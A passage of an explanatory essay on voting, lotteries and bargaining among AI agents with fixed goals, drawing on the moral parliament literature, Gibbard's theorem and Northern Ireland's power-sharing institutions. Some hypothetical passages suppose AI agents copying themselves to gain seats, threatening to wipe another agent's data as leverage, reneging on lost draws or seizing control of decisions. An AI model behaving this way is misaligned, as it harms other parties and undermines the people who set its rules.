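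Like the losing party in the coin-toss country, the losing delegate might stay if it expected to change places with the others. If the group votes repeatedly on plans like these, the exclusive plan always passes, and each delegate is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, a delegate averages about 60 points a vote. It would average about 42 from the fallbacks and 56 if the group always chose the requester's compromise. Majority rule is therefore better for all three in the long run, even though one delegate loses each time. A delegate that has just lost 9 points does better by staying if it gives each vote at least a third as much weight as the one before.

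But if the same delegate is always left out, it loses 9 points in every vote and has no reason to stay, however patient it is.

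## A parliament that decides by lot

A delegate that the majority always leaves out would have more reason to stay if the group sometimes decided by lottery. Suppose the group draws one ballot at random and adopts the option it names. A delegate with a tenth of the ballots then gets its way about a tenth of the time, even if all the others unite against it.

The best-known version of this idea comes from philosophers working on a different problem.

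### The moral parliament

A person can know all the relevant facts and still be unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that such a person imagine a parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain on behalf of their theories, trade support on one issue for support on another, and vote. The person then does what the parliament decides.

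Under ordinary majority rule, a theory with 51% credence would decide everything. To prevent this, Bostrom proposed that the delegates believe a lottery settles each vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large party then has a reason to bargain with a small one. There is actually no lottery, and the option with the most votes wins, so the person never has to act on an option that hardly any delegates support.

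*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) applies this to a woman called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about pigs but not clams, so they want the linguine. Ten care about all animals and want the curry. The last 20 forbid pork but accept either of the other dishes.

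Kira would eat the pie if she followed the theory she finds most likely, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it, while each of the other dishes has opponents who would bargain to keep it out of the draw.

### When the delegates are separate agents

Bostrom, Newberry and Ord were describing one person's deliberation. Three things change when the delegates are separate agents with power of their own.

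Newberry and Ord concede that delegates in a real parliament would eventually see through the pretense that a lottery decides the vote. An agent with 60 of the 100 seats would notice that it never lost, and would stop making concessions. The draw therefore has to be real, and the agents have to be able to check it. For example, each agent could seal a number from 0 to 99, and the last two digits of the total could pick the winning seat. The result is random as long as at least one agent chose its number at random. The group also needs a penalty for any agent that refuses to open its number after seeing that it will lose.

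The agents also need another way to allocate seats, since nobody's credence can determine each agent's share. If every program got one seat, an agent could gain seats by copying itself. Allocating seats by the machines each agent contributes would avoid that, but the agents would still argue over what counts as a contribution.

Finally, unlike the moral theories in Kira's head, an agent that loses a draw may be able to leave the parliament or seize control of the means of carrying out its decisions.

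### Sixty, thirty and ten seats

Suppose Forecast has 60 seats, Prover has 30 and Archive has 10. They have to settle the night schedule, a software upgrade and the use of some spare disks. Each agent has its own plan for each issue, and scores points only when its plan wins:

| | Forecast (60 seats) | Prover (30 seats) | Archive (10 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of winning the schedule | 80 | 30 | 10 |
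| Value of winning the upgrade | 18 | 60 | 10 |
| Value of winning the disks | 2 | 10 | 80 |
| **Total under majority rule** | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected total from three draws** | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| **Total from a trade** | 80 | 60 | 80 |

Under majority rule, Forecast wins every issue. With a separate draw on each issue, every agent expects a total equal to its number of seats. Under the trade, all 100 delegates vote for Forecast's schedule, Prover's upgrade and Archive's plan for the disks, so the result is the same whichever ballot is drawn. Each agent gives way on what matters less to it, and all three do better than they would from separate draws without the trade.

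No pair could make both its members better off by excluding the third agent. For example, if Forecast and Prover withheld the disks from Archive, Archive's ten ballots would stay in all three draws. Forecast would then expect 0.9 × 82 = 73.8 points instead of 80.

The lottery does not determine how the agents should divide the gains from trade. Prover expects 30 points without a deal, so it would accept anything better than a 50% chance of getting its upgrade, and Forecast could insist on the rest. Forecast also gives up 20 points compared with majority rule, so it has a reason to accept the parliament only if the others would otherwise leave and take away something it values at more than 20 points.

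### Why the ballots are honest

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem covers only voting rules that don't use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether lotteries could help. He considered every rule that takes the voters' strict rankings (no ties) and gives each option a probability of winning. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can raise its expected utility by misreporting its ranking.

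Drawing one ballot from a hat and adopting its first choice is strategy-proof. So is Gibbard's other example, drawing two options from a hat and letting a majority choose between them. He proved that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over rules in which only one voter's ballot has any influence and rules in which only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options, and the rule must never pick an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative, the only strategy-proof rules left are random dictatorships, which pick a voter by lottery and adopt that voter's first choice.

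Random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie. An agent's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the issue. Naming anything but its true favourite can therefore only hurt the agent, however the others vote. Even an agent whose goal gives no weight to honesty will vote honestly, and it doesn't need to know anything about the others' goals to do so.

But Gibbard also proved that if a strategy-proof rule must never produce a lottery that every voter would exchange for another one, the only rule left is plain dictatorship, in which the same voter always decides. A random dictatorship can produce such a lottery, as in the example with three issues, where all three agents prefer the trade to the draws.

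Bargaining before the vote recovers those gains, but it again gives the agents reasons to lie. Forecast could pretend to want the disks badly so that it gets something in return for conceding them. It could also break its promises, because an agent always does best in a draw by voting for its own plan. If the ballots were secret, Forecast could vote for its own plans on all three issues and expect another 0.6 × (18 + 2) = 12 points. If all three agents did this, they would be back at 60, 30 and 10. The trade therefore needs open ballots and a penalty for breaking promises, or software that casts the promised votes.

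Newberry and Ord can avoid the first problem by stipulating that their imaginary delegates don't misreport what they want, which nobody can do for real agents.

Gibbard considered all of these rules unattractive and took his theorem as bad news. In *Rolling the Dice*, Brandt (2017) thinks the theorem is much more positive than those about voting without chance, because a random dictatorship that gives every voter an equal chance of deciding the outcome is quite fair.

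The result weakens when agents are indifferent between some options, as agents with narrow goals often will be. If Archive's ballot is drawn on an issue that doesn't affect backups, it might pick a plan needlessly bad for the other two. The usual fix is to draw a second agent to choose among the options the first likes equally, then a third. Agents still have no reason to misreport their preferences. However, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to such cases can be both strategy-proof and always efficient.

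### Bargaining without a draw

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament's votes with a weighted form of Nash's rule. Each theory's gain over its fallback is raised to the power of its credence, and the person chooses the option with the highest product. For the three agents this means maximising

(u_F − d_F)^0.6 × (u_P − d_P)^0.3 × (u_A − d_A)^0.1

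where each u is an agent's utility under the deal and each d is its fallback. If the fallback is the three separate draws, the formula picks exactly the trade in the table, with gains of 20, 30 and 70.

Moral theories have no obvious fallback, because nothing actually happens when they "fail to agree". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider giving each theory its worst available outcome, letting a randomly drawn theory decide, or having the person do nothing. Separate agents have a real fallback, so the result of their bargaining depends on their power as well as their seats.

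When two theories disagree about the only two options and each theory's fallback is its worst outcome, the weighted bargaining rule recommends the same lottery as random dictatorship. The two methods diverge when a good compromise exists. Suppose each theory assigns 1 to its own favourite and 0 to the other's, and both assign 0.7 to a third option. At equal credence, random dictatorship gives each theory an expected value of 0.5. The weighted rule instead picks the compromise, and would do so at any credence between 30% and 70%.

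The main weakness of the approach is that its advice changes with the way someone divides up the decisions. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. One cares mostly about extinction and slightly prefers killing one, and the other cares mostly about not killing and slightly prefers helping the homeless:

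| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny makes the decisions separately, she tosses a coin for each under the rule, which is worth 0 on average to each theory. If she makes them together, she lets two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, which is worth 9 to each.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that a weighted sum of the theories' values is better than bargaining. They think the most plausible reason to disagree is that a very improbable theory can dominate the decision in a weighted sum if the stakes are enormous according to that theory. The parliament resists this because a delegate gets no extra seats by caring more. But Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament can also form majority cycles.

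### How fixed goals respond to a draw

Unlike majority rule, the lottery gives a permanent minority a chance to win. Over 20 votes, Archive has an 88% chance of winning at least one, even if nobody agrees to trade with it. In return, the majority gets its way less often. In Brandt's example, two of three voters prefer option a and the third prefers option b. Majority rule satisfies a voter two-thirds of the time on average, and the lottery five-ninths of the time.

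Brandt also warns that the lottery can pick options that most members oppose, which may lead to strong opposition or even resistance. Even an agent that welcomed the draw beforehand may renege after losing it, as Bob might after the bet on the cake. Suppose every vote is worth 100 points to the winner and nothing to the others. Forecast expects 60 points a vote if it stays and could get 50 a vote by leaving, but it has just lost a draw, so staying gets it nothing this time. Like a party that has lost an election, it stays only if later votes matter enough to it. In this example, it must give each vote at least 5/6 as much weight as the one before.

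Deciding by lot is harder for an agent to accept when one of the possible plans would ruin it. Suppose Archive's favourite plan for the disks would wipe Forecast's data, and Forecast would lose 1,000 points. A 10% chance of this is an expected loss of 100 points, as much as Forecast could gain by winning all three issues in the table. If Archive put such a plan on its ballots in ten votes, with a 10% chance each time, it would have a 65% chance of winning at least one draw.

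Newberry and Ord see it as an advantage that a large party has a strong incentive to offer a small one enough to keep ballots it would hate out of the draw. But this also rewards a small party for finding plans that others would hate. Even if Archive gained only one point more from wiping the data than from a harmless plan, Forecast would have reason to give up almost 100 points to get the destructive plan off the ballot. If Archive really prefers that plan, even slightly, its threat is credible without any commitment.

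### Limiting what the draw can decide

The group could rule out any plan that leaves a member worse off than its fallback would. Someone would then have to judge which plans do that, and Forecast has a reason to claim that everything Archive proposes does. If each agent could strike out plans just by making that claim, the group would be back to vetoes and deadlock.

Applying such a limit to each issue separately would also block useful trades, because an agent may accept a loss on one issue in return for a larger gain on another. The agents could avoid this by voting on packages that cover several issues. With three plans for each issue, however, the number of possible packages grows from 27 for three issues to about 3.5 billion for 20.

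Newberry and Ord face the same choice. If the parliament takes up narrow questions one at a time, it may make a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than another available series. If it takes up everything at once, the decision becomes too complex to give practical guidance. They recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for well-defined decisions with significant moral stakes. That is reasonable advice for one person, but agents with opposed goals will disagree about which decisions belong together. For example, Archive would rather settle the disks and the schedule together, while an agent that cared only about the schedule would not.

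Requiring a minimum share of the vote would be simpler. If only options with at least 15% of the ballots entered the draw, Archive couldn't ruin anyone alone, but it also couldn't win anything without allies. Brandt describes another alternative, the maximal lottery, which always chooses an option that beats every other in a majority vote and uses chance only when no such option exists. That would be a sensible way to end a majority cycle, but Forecast, with 60 seats, would win everything again.

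If the agents can divide a resource, they can share it instead of drawing lots. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) discusses splitting charitable donations in proportion to a donor's credence in each moral theory, an approach it says philanthropists already use for billions of dollars. Forecast, Prover and Archive could split 100 machine-hours 60/30/10. If each hour is worth the same to an agent, its share is worth as much as its chance of winning all 100 hours in a draw, and no agent is left with nothing. Sharing doesn't work for a software upgrade that is useless unless it is complete.

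Agents that face many such choices can share them out over time. *Proportional Representation for AI* discusses rules that give groups proportional influence over a sequence of decisions, including decisions about how to merge the outputs of several language models. In the simplest arrangement, Forecast would settle six of every ten issues, Prover three and Archive one. The order would then matter, because Archive would want to use its turn to decide about the disks.

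### Parliaments with AI delegates

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applied a similar idea to agents that learn by trial and error. It recommends that each moral theory have influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of the scale it uses to score actions, and proposes voting to achieve this.

*Automated Parliaments* (Forster, Ouwerx and Ragoler, 2023) presents a design for a parliament of language models that answers moral questions. Each delegate represents a theory such as utilitarianism and consists of three models. One writes an answer, one edits the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory, and one scores every answer from 0 to 1. After all the delegates have made their edits, the answer with the highest weighted total score wins. The design was inspired by Newberry and Ord, but its last step is closer to a weighted sum than to a lottery.

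Forster and colleagues tested only the scoring. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with human scores for three moral theories, then had them score 20 more. The error was 35% to 72% lower than when the same chatbots gave each answer a single moral score. However, the chatbots had seen no examples when they gave single scores, and a single score can't match three different human scores. For example, the human scores for the answer that lying is acceptable to prevent greater harm were 0 for deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a parliament would make better decisions, and it involved no bargaining.

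Language models may also be poor at representing a fixed view. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that groups of identical models gave more utilitarian judgements after deliberating than the models gave individually. In a moral parliament, such a shift could change the balance between theories even if each theory kept the same number of seats.

Newer work has moved from imaginary delegates towards agents that represent actual people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes building personalised AI agents to speak for people in group decisions, then using them in real deliberations.

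*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies random dictatorship to the question of whose preferences an AI model should follow. In principle, a developer could draw one person at random and deploy that person's ideal model. The paper shows that the developer could instead aim for a single model whose effects are the weighted average of the effects of everyone's ideal models. It assumes that preferences are linear in those effects, so the average is worth as much to each person as the lottery, without anyone having to lose a draw.

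The averaged model also keeps the lottery's fault of ignoring how strongly people feel. When a majority has only weak preferences, following them can do disproportionate harm to a minority. Forecast cares very little about the spare disks and Archive cares a great deal, but Forecast's plan for them still has a 60% chance.

None of these projects had AI agents with opposed goals bargain under a real draw, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether such agents would find the trades or honour the results.

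### A delegate that rejects the draw

An agent that denies the parliament's legitimacy can't stop it by refusing to vote. If Archive casts no ballots, Forecast's chance on each issue rises from 60% to 67% and Prover's from 30% to 33%, so a boycott hurts only Archive. It does better to vote, keep what it wins and refuse to hand over what it loses. If the cluster's software carries out every result automatically, Archive can't refuse, whatever it thinks of the draw. If Archive controls the disks itself, the others need some way to make refusing worse for it than complying.

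A rejecter can also use the draw against the parliament. Suppose Archive writes "dissolve the parliament" on all ten of its ballots at every vote. The motion has a 10% chance of passing each time, and a better than even chance of passing within seven votes, although 90 of the 100 delegates oppose it. Under majority rule it would never pass. The members can prevent this by keeping the parliament's own rules out of the draw, but then the draw gives Archive no chance of getting the one thing it wants.

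## Northern Ireland: sharing power with parties that reject the state

Archive wanted to dissolve the parliament it sat in. Sinn Féin, the largest party in Northern Ireland's regional Assembly, has a similar aim. It wants to take Northern Ireland out of the United Kingdom and unite it with the Republic of Ireland. It shares the top office in the regional government with the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which is committed to keeping Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom.

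Britain partitioned Ireland in 1921 and drew the border so that Northern Ireland had a Protestant majority. Most Protestants are unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and most Catholics are nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Unionists governed alone for fifty years, while many Catholics faced discrimination in jobs, housing and local elections. From the late 1960s, fighting between the Irish Republican Army (IRA), unionist paramilitaries and British forces killed about 3,500 people. The British government imposed direct rule from London in 1972. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 ended most of the violence, and 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved it the following month.

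### Lijphart's four elements

The agreement closely follows a model of power-sharing that the political scientist Arend Lijphart developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He wanted to explain why the Netherlands was a stable democracy even though its Catholics, Protestants and secular groups had separate schools, newspapers and trade unions. He concluded that their leaders kept the peace by governing together, and he identified four elements:

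- Joint government: the leaders of all the main groups share executive power.
- Proportionality: seats, public jobs and money roughly follow the size of each group.
- Group autonomy: each group runs the matters that concern only itself.
- Mutual veto: each group can block decisions that threaten its vital interests.

The elements depend on one another. A minority with seats in a joint government but no veto could still lose every vote, and vetoes cause less deadlock if the groups settle many matters separately. In Northern Ireland, autonomy mainly concerns schools. Catholic and Irish-language schools receive public money, as do the state schools that most Protestants attend. Proportionality extended to the police, who recruited equal numbers of Catholics and non-Catholics for ten years.

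In 1975, Lijphart doubted that Northern Ireland could adopt his model, because unionists could win a majority on their own and had little reason to share power. The year before, a power-sharing government had collapsed after five months when unionist workers went on strike. But the British government refused to bring back majority rule, so the unionists' alternative to sharing power became direct rule from London, in which the Irish government had a consultative role from 1985. This made sharing power with nationalists more attractive than it had been when the alternative was governing alone.

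### Two ways to count a vote

Every member of the Assembly registers as a Unionist, a Nationalist or Other. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but some need cross-community support. Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, a motion has this support if it passes either of two tests. Parallel consent requires a majority of the members voting, including a majority of both the Nationalists and the Unionists. The weighted majority test requires 60% of the members voting, including 40% of each of these two groups.

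The 2022 election returned 37 Unionists, 35 Nationalists and 18 Others. If all 90 members vote, a motion needs these numbers:

| Test | All members | Nationalists | Unionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel consent | 46 of 90 | 18 of 35 | 19 of 37 |
| Weighted majority | 54 of 90 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 37 |

The DUP won 25 seats. If the party opposes a motion, at most 12 Unionists can support the motion, so it fails both tests. Sinn Féin won 27 seats, so at most eight Nationalists can support a motion that Sinn Féin opposes. Each party is therefore a veto player in these votes, although neither holds a third of the Assembly.

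Members who register as Other count only towards the total. In November 2001, David Trimble of the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) stood for re-election as First Minister, the joint head of the government. More than 70% of the Assembly supported him, but just under half of the Unionists did, so he lost. Three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither community, then re-registered as Unionists, and he won a second vote four days after the first. The law now lets members change their registration only if they also join, leave or change a party. A group of AI agents that counted votes by category would need a similar restriction, since each agent would have a reason to register in the category where its vote mattered most.

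### The petition of concern

Members can also demand cross-community support for a decision that would otherwise need only a simple majority. Under the original *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, any 30 members could do this by signing a petition of concern. The DUP won 38 seats in 2011, enough to bring a petition alone. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* covers the Assembly's 2011–2016 term. In 2015 a narrow majority voted to allow same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked it. The British Parliament legalised it four years later, when Northern Ireland had no government.

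A 2022 Act of Parliament tightened the rule. Under its section on *Petitions of concern*, the 30 members can't all come from one party, and 30 members must confirm the petition after 14 days. Members can no longer use a petition to protect a member from punishment for misconduct, or to block the first vote on a bill's general principles. By November 2026 the Assembly still hadn't updated its procedures to match the Act. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern* announced proposals that need cross-community approval.

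The need for a second party makes some difference. That month the DUP wanted to block a bill on feeding poor children during school holidays but reportedly couldn't get the UUP to join it, according to Republican News' *Unionist veto recalls the Orange state* (2026), a strongly partisan account from the nationalist side. The UUP did join the DUP against a Sinn Féin bill that would have made the education department plan for enough staff in Irish-language schools. That bill failed because the main unionist parties all opposed it, although 43 of the 73 members present supported it, according to Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont*.

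Lijphart intended the veto for a group's vital interests, but the signatories of a petition don't have to prove that one is at stake. The bill's sponsor said the DUP was using the petition to punish Sinn Féin over an unrelated dispute. Agents with fixed goals would do the same whenever it served those goals, because they could use a veto over anything another agent wants to bargain over everything else.

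Some government bills never reach a vote in the Assembly because ministers must approve them first. In May 2026, ministers failed to agree on Sinn Féin's Good Jobs Bill, which would have strengthened workers' rights. According to The Journal's *Andy Burnham's visit brought no Stormont breakthrough. Will the Executive survive?*, the DUP offered to speed up parts of the bill if Sinn Féin dropped the provisions on trade unions, but Sinn Féin refused. By 30 November, Arthur Cox was advising employers in *Northern Ireland's Good Jobs Bill* (2026) that none of it would become law before the election in May 2027. Both parties may have preferred the reduced bill to nothing. But Sinn Féin could also hope to pass the full version after the election, so refusing the offer did not necessarily mean giving up the bill.

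### Ministries by formula

Rival parties that had to negotiate a coalition might never form one. Northern Ireland avoids most of that negotiation with the d'Hondt method, named after the Belgian lawyer Victor D'Hondt. The parties take turns to choose ministries. At each turn the next choice goes to the party with the highest value of

seats / (1 + ministries it has already chosen)

Four parties took office in February 2024. Seven ministries were available under the formula:

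| Party | Seats | Value with no ministries | Value with one | Value with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinn Féin | 27 | 27 (1st choice) | 13.5 (4th) | 9 (joint 6th) |
| DUP | 25 | 25 (2nd) | 12.5 (5th) | 8.3 |
| Alliance | 17 | 17 (3rd) | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| UUP | 9 | 9 (joint 6th) | 4.5 | 3 |

Sinn Féin therefore gets three ministries, the DUP two, and Alliance and the UUP one each. The tie at 9 affects only the order, because two ministries remain at that point. This matches the 2024 government, in which Sinn Féin took the economy, finance and infrastructure, the DUP took education and communities, Alliance took agriculture and the environment, and the UUP took health. Alliance also got the justice ministry, which the Assembly fills by a separate cross-community vote. If the formula had allocated an eighth ministry, Alliance would have won it with a value of 8.5. The Social Democratic and Labour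 Party (SDLP), a nationalist party with eight seats, would still have had no ministry, and it went into opposition.

No party has to approve another party's ministers or agree on a programme with it. If a party refuses its turn, its choice passes to a rival, so the refusal can't stop the government from forming.

The top office is instead shared by two people. The largest party nominates the First Minister, and the largest party from another community nominates the deputy First Minister, who has equal power despite the title. If one resigns, the other loses office too, so either party can bring down the government.

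### Accepting a procedure and rejecting the state

The parties to the agreement agreed that the people of Northern Ireland would decide whether it should be part of the United Kingdom. Under the 1998 Act, Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom unless a majority of its people vote to leave in a referendum. If they vote for a united Ireland, the British government must put proposals to Parliament to carry that out. The Republic of Ireland also removed its claim to the territory from its constitution.

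Unionists could tell their supporters that the Union was safe for as long as most people wanted it, and nationalists could tell theirs that it was no longer permanent. Each side could go on denying the other's constitutional claim. However, the British government decides when to hold a referendum, unless a vote for unity seems likely, in which case it must call one. When the power-sharing government returned in 2024, TRT World's *Michelle O'Neill makes history as N.Ireland's first nationalist leader* noted that polls consistently showed a clear majority for staying in the United Kingdom.

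Sinn Féin takes its seats in the Assembly at Stormont, but it has never taken the seats it wins in the British Parliament at Westminster. MPs must swear or affirm allegiance to the monarch, which the party refuses to do. The Assembly has no such oath, and its ministers pledge to use only peaceful and democratic means. The party also has more at stake at Stormont, where its 27 seats bring it three ministries, the First Minister's office and a veto. Its seven seats at Westminster are just over 1% of the total.

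Sinn Féin's conduct during Brexit suggests that it stays away from Westminster even when it has something to gain there. In April 2019, MPs rejected a non-binding motion for a customs union with the European Union by 276 votes to 273. Sinn Féin opposed Brexit and feared new checks at the Irish border, and its seven votes could have carried the motion, but it still stayed away. That looks more like a fixed demand than a calculation about a single vote, though the party may also have thought that breaking a long-standing promise would lose it support.

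The DUP accepted the state but rejected the agreement, and campaigned against it in 1998. In 1999 it took the two ministries it was due under the d'Hondt method, but its ministers refused to attend government meetings with Sinn Féin. If the DUP had left the posts empty, they would have gone to other parties. By late 2003, it was the largest party. In 2007 its leader, Ian Paisley, who had spent decades opposing any compromise with nationalists, became First Minister alongside Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander. The parties had changed some of the rules by then, so the DUP could claim it was joining a different agreement.

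### Boycotts and suspensions

Northern Ireland has gone without a full government for nearly ten of the 27 years since it first received one under the agreement:

| Period | Cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2000 | London suspended the government because the IRA hadn't begun to disarm | The IRA promised to put its weapons beyond use |
| October 2002 to May 2007 | Police investigated an alleged IRA spy ring at Stormont, and unionists threatened to leave | The IRA disarmed, Sinn Féin accepted the police, and the DUP agreed to share office |
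| January 2017 to January 2020 | Sinn Féin withdrew its deputy First Minister over the DUP's role in a costly green-heating scheme | The parties accepted a deal from London and Dublin |
| February 2022 to February 2024 | The DUP withdrew its First Minister over post-Brexit checks on goods from Great Britain | The DUP made a deal with London on trade |

London also suspended the institutions for one day on two occasions in 2001, to gain time for talks.

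Both of the most recent collapses followed a resignation by one of the two top ministers. The 2022 Act softened the consequences by letting the other ministers stay on as caretakers for up to 48 weeks, but either party can still cause a collapse. Two proposals from 2026 would take that power away. Sinn Féin suggested letting smaller parties replace larger ones that leave, which Emerson (2026), in *Sinn Féin's plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they're being ignored*, calls opt-out power-sharing. The SDLP's plan would pass a refused nomination for either top post to the next eligible party, according to the summary in 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026).

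Such a rule would work for the top posts much as d'Hondt does for ministries, so a party that walked out would mainly hurt itself. If the DUP left under the SDLP's plan, the UUP could nominate the deputy First Minister. The DUP's 25 members could still vote down anything that needed cross-community support, including the budget, but they would have to attend to do so, because the tests count only members who vote. If the DUP also stayed out of the Assembly, only 12 Unionists would remain, and the UUP's nine would satisfy either test.

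### The crisis of autumn 2026

The latest crisis began with a march by the Orange Order, a Protestant fraternity. It had permission to parade along the Garvaghy Road, a mainly nationalist area of Portadown, for the first time in almost 30 years. On 27 September, protesters blocked the road. First Minister Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin joined them, and the police began investigating the protest.

The three main unionist parties backed motions to exclude O'Neill and three other Sinn Féin ministers from office for a year. According to The Irish Times' *Three unionist parties back motion of no confidence in Michelle O'Neill* (2026), such motions need majorities of both Nationalists and Unionists. Sinn Féin has most of the Nationalist seats, so it can veto its own removal. O'Neill said she was fully committed to the agreement but would stand against the law when it was wrong. She was rejecting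 one lawful decision, about the parade, while claiming to accept the arrangement as a whole. Unionists replied that her pledge of office didn't allow that distinction.

The DUP could have removed O'Neill at once by withdrawing its deputy First Minister, Emma Little-Pengelly, and two of its politicians called for this. Instead, it took the milder step of having Little-Pengelly stop attending joint engagements and refuse the permission that O'Neill needs to carry out official engagements alone, as The Journal's *O'Neill hits out at 'undemocratic' DUP block of engagements* reports. One of the two politicians, the MP Carla Lockhart, then left the party. On 22 November, The Irish Times (2026) was still urging the DUP to drop the block.

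Slugger O'Toole's *O'Neill must go Carla?* (2026), a commentary on a political blog, describes what the DUP would have lost by withdrawing fully. Public spending would have been frozen at 95%, Northern Ireland would have lost new money from the British budget, and the DUP would have taken the blame. Voters would probably have returned O'Neill to office in May anyway. On this account, the DUP stayed because leaving would have gained it seven months at most. These incentives are enough to make an agreement self-enforcing, but only if the party's leaders judge them the same way and survive the anger of supporters who don't.

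The government was barely working by early December, when the two leaders were about to meet the Prime Minister. Eight months into the financial year, it had no budget, and ministers had refused an extra £1.5 billion over three years as too little, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham Meets Stormont Leaders To Resolve Budget Impasse*, HeadTopics' summary of a BBC report from that time.

### Horowitz's criticism and Lijphart's reply

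Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of ethnic conflict, argued that Lijphart's model gives leaders the wrong incentives. Leaders who are elected by their own community and sure of a place in government need no votes from the other side. Their main rivals are hardliners in their own community, who can accuse them of giving too much away. Mutual vetoes then produce deadlock, and the parties that hold these vetoes can block any attempt to reform them. Horowitz also asked why a majority would agree to share power.

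Horowitz preferred electoral rules that make politicians seek support from the other community. One is the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates. The last-placed candidate drops out and their votes transfer to each voter's next choice, until someone has a majority. Suppose 42 of 100 voters put a hardline unionist first, 33 put a moderate unionist first and 25 put a nationalist first. The nationalist drops out, and if the nationalist's supporters all rank the moderate next, the moderate wins by 58 to 42. The moderate therefore has a reason to offer nationalist voters something before the election.

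This depends on how many first-preference votes each candidate gets. If 40 voters favor the nationalist, 33 the hardline unionist and 27 the moderate unionist, the moderate is eliminated first. The hardliner then wins by 60 to 40 if the moderate's supporters prefer another unionist to a nationalist. Northern Ireland uses ranked ballots for the Assembly, but each constituency elects five members, so a candidate needs only about a sixth of the votes. A party can usually get that many from its own community.

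Lijphart replied that minorities want representatives of their own, and that influence over which member of the majority wins is a poor substitute. He also thought power-sharing gave leaders a good reason to compromise, because they wanted to stay in office and couldn't govern otherwise. Horowitz's proposal had very little record of success. Fiji adopted the alternative vote in 1997 and had a coup three years later, though one case is weak evidence.

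Northern Ireland gives each of them some support. In 2003 the DUP overtook the more moderate UUP, and Sinn Féin overtook the SDLP, as Horowitz would have expected. But both winners softened their positions before sharing office. In *Extremist Outbidding in Ethnic Party Systems Is Not Inevitable*, Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary (2009) argued that voters had chosen them to negotiate hardest within the new system, not to destroy it. The DUP's situation in 2026 fits Horowitz better, because the party has to worry about Traditional Unionist Voice, a smaller, harder-line party that had called for the institutions to collapse.

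If AI agents have fixed goals and fixed numbers of votes, hardliners can't win supporters away from cooperative agents. The problem could return if people choose which agents represent them, because they may replace a cooperative agent with a tougher one.

### Does power-sharing prolong peace?

In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. They distinguished four kinds of power-sharing, which divide political office, territory, control of the armed forces and economic resources. The more of these a settlement included, the more likely peace was to last.

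That is encouraging, but 38 is a small number of cases, and nobody assigned the settlements at random. Enemies who were already tired of fighting may have found it easier to agree on more kinds of power-sharing. Hartzell and Hoddie also counted promises, which the parties may not have kept.

Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson (2008) addressed the last point in *From Words to Deeds*, which covers 83 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Peace was more likely to last when the parties carried out the military and territorial terms, but carrying out the terms on political office made no clear difference. They suggest that a party gives up a lot when it merges armies or cedes territory, so doing either shows that it means to keep the peace, while a party that accepts a ministry gives up little and can easily leave. By the same reasoning, Prover would reassure Forecast more by handing over machines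 than by accepting a seat on a committee.

In *Safeguarding Democracy* (2017), Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm used worldwide data from 1975 to 2015 to study the survival of democracy rather than of peace. Institutions that guarantee groups a place in government helped democracies survive only in countries recovering from conflict, and institutions that spread power among regions made democracy less stable in those countries. Only limits on leaders, such as independent courts and civilian control of the army, helped both in those countries and elsewhere. The findings on guaranteed places and limits on leaders are relevant to Northern Ireland, which has a guaranteed joint government and courts that can overrule it.

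Large-scale violence didn't return during the suspensions, which left Northern Ireland without a full government for nearly ten years, so the joint government can't have been the only thing that kept the peace from month to month. It may still have mattered that each side expected the government to be restored.

### Stedman's kinds of spoiler

Some leaders try to wreck a settlement because peace threatens their power or their beliefs. Stephen Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997) calls those who use violence to do this spoilers and classifies them by their goals. A limited spoiler has a specific aim, such as security or a share of office, and may stop once it gets it. A greedy spoiler wants more when taking it is easy and less when it is risky. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not settle for part of it.

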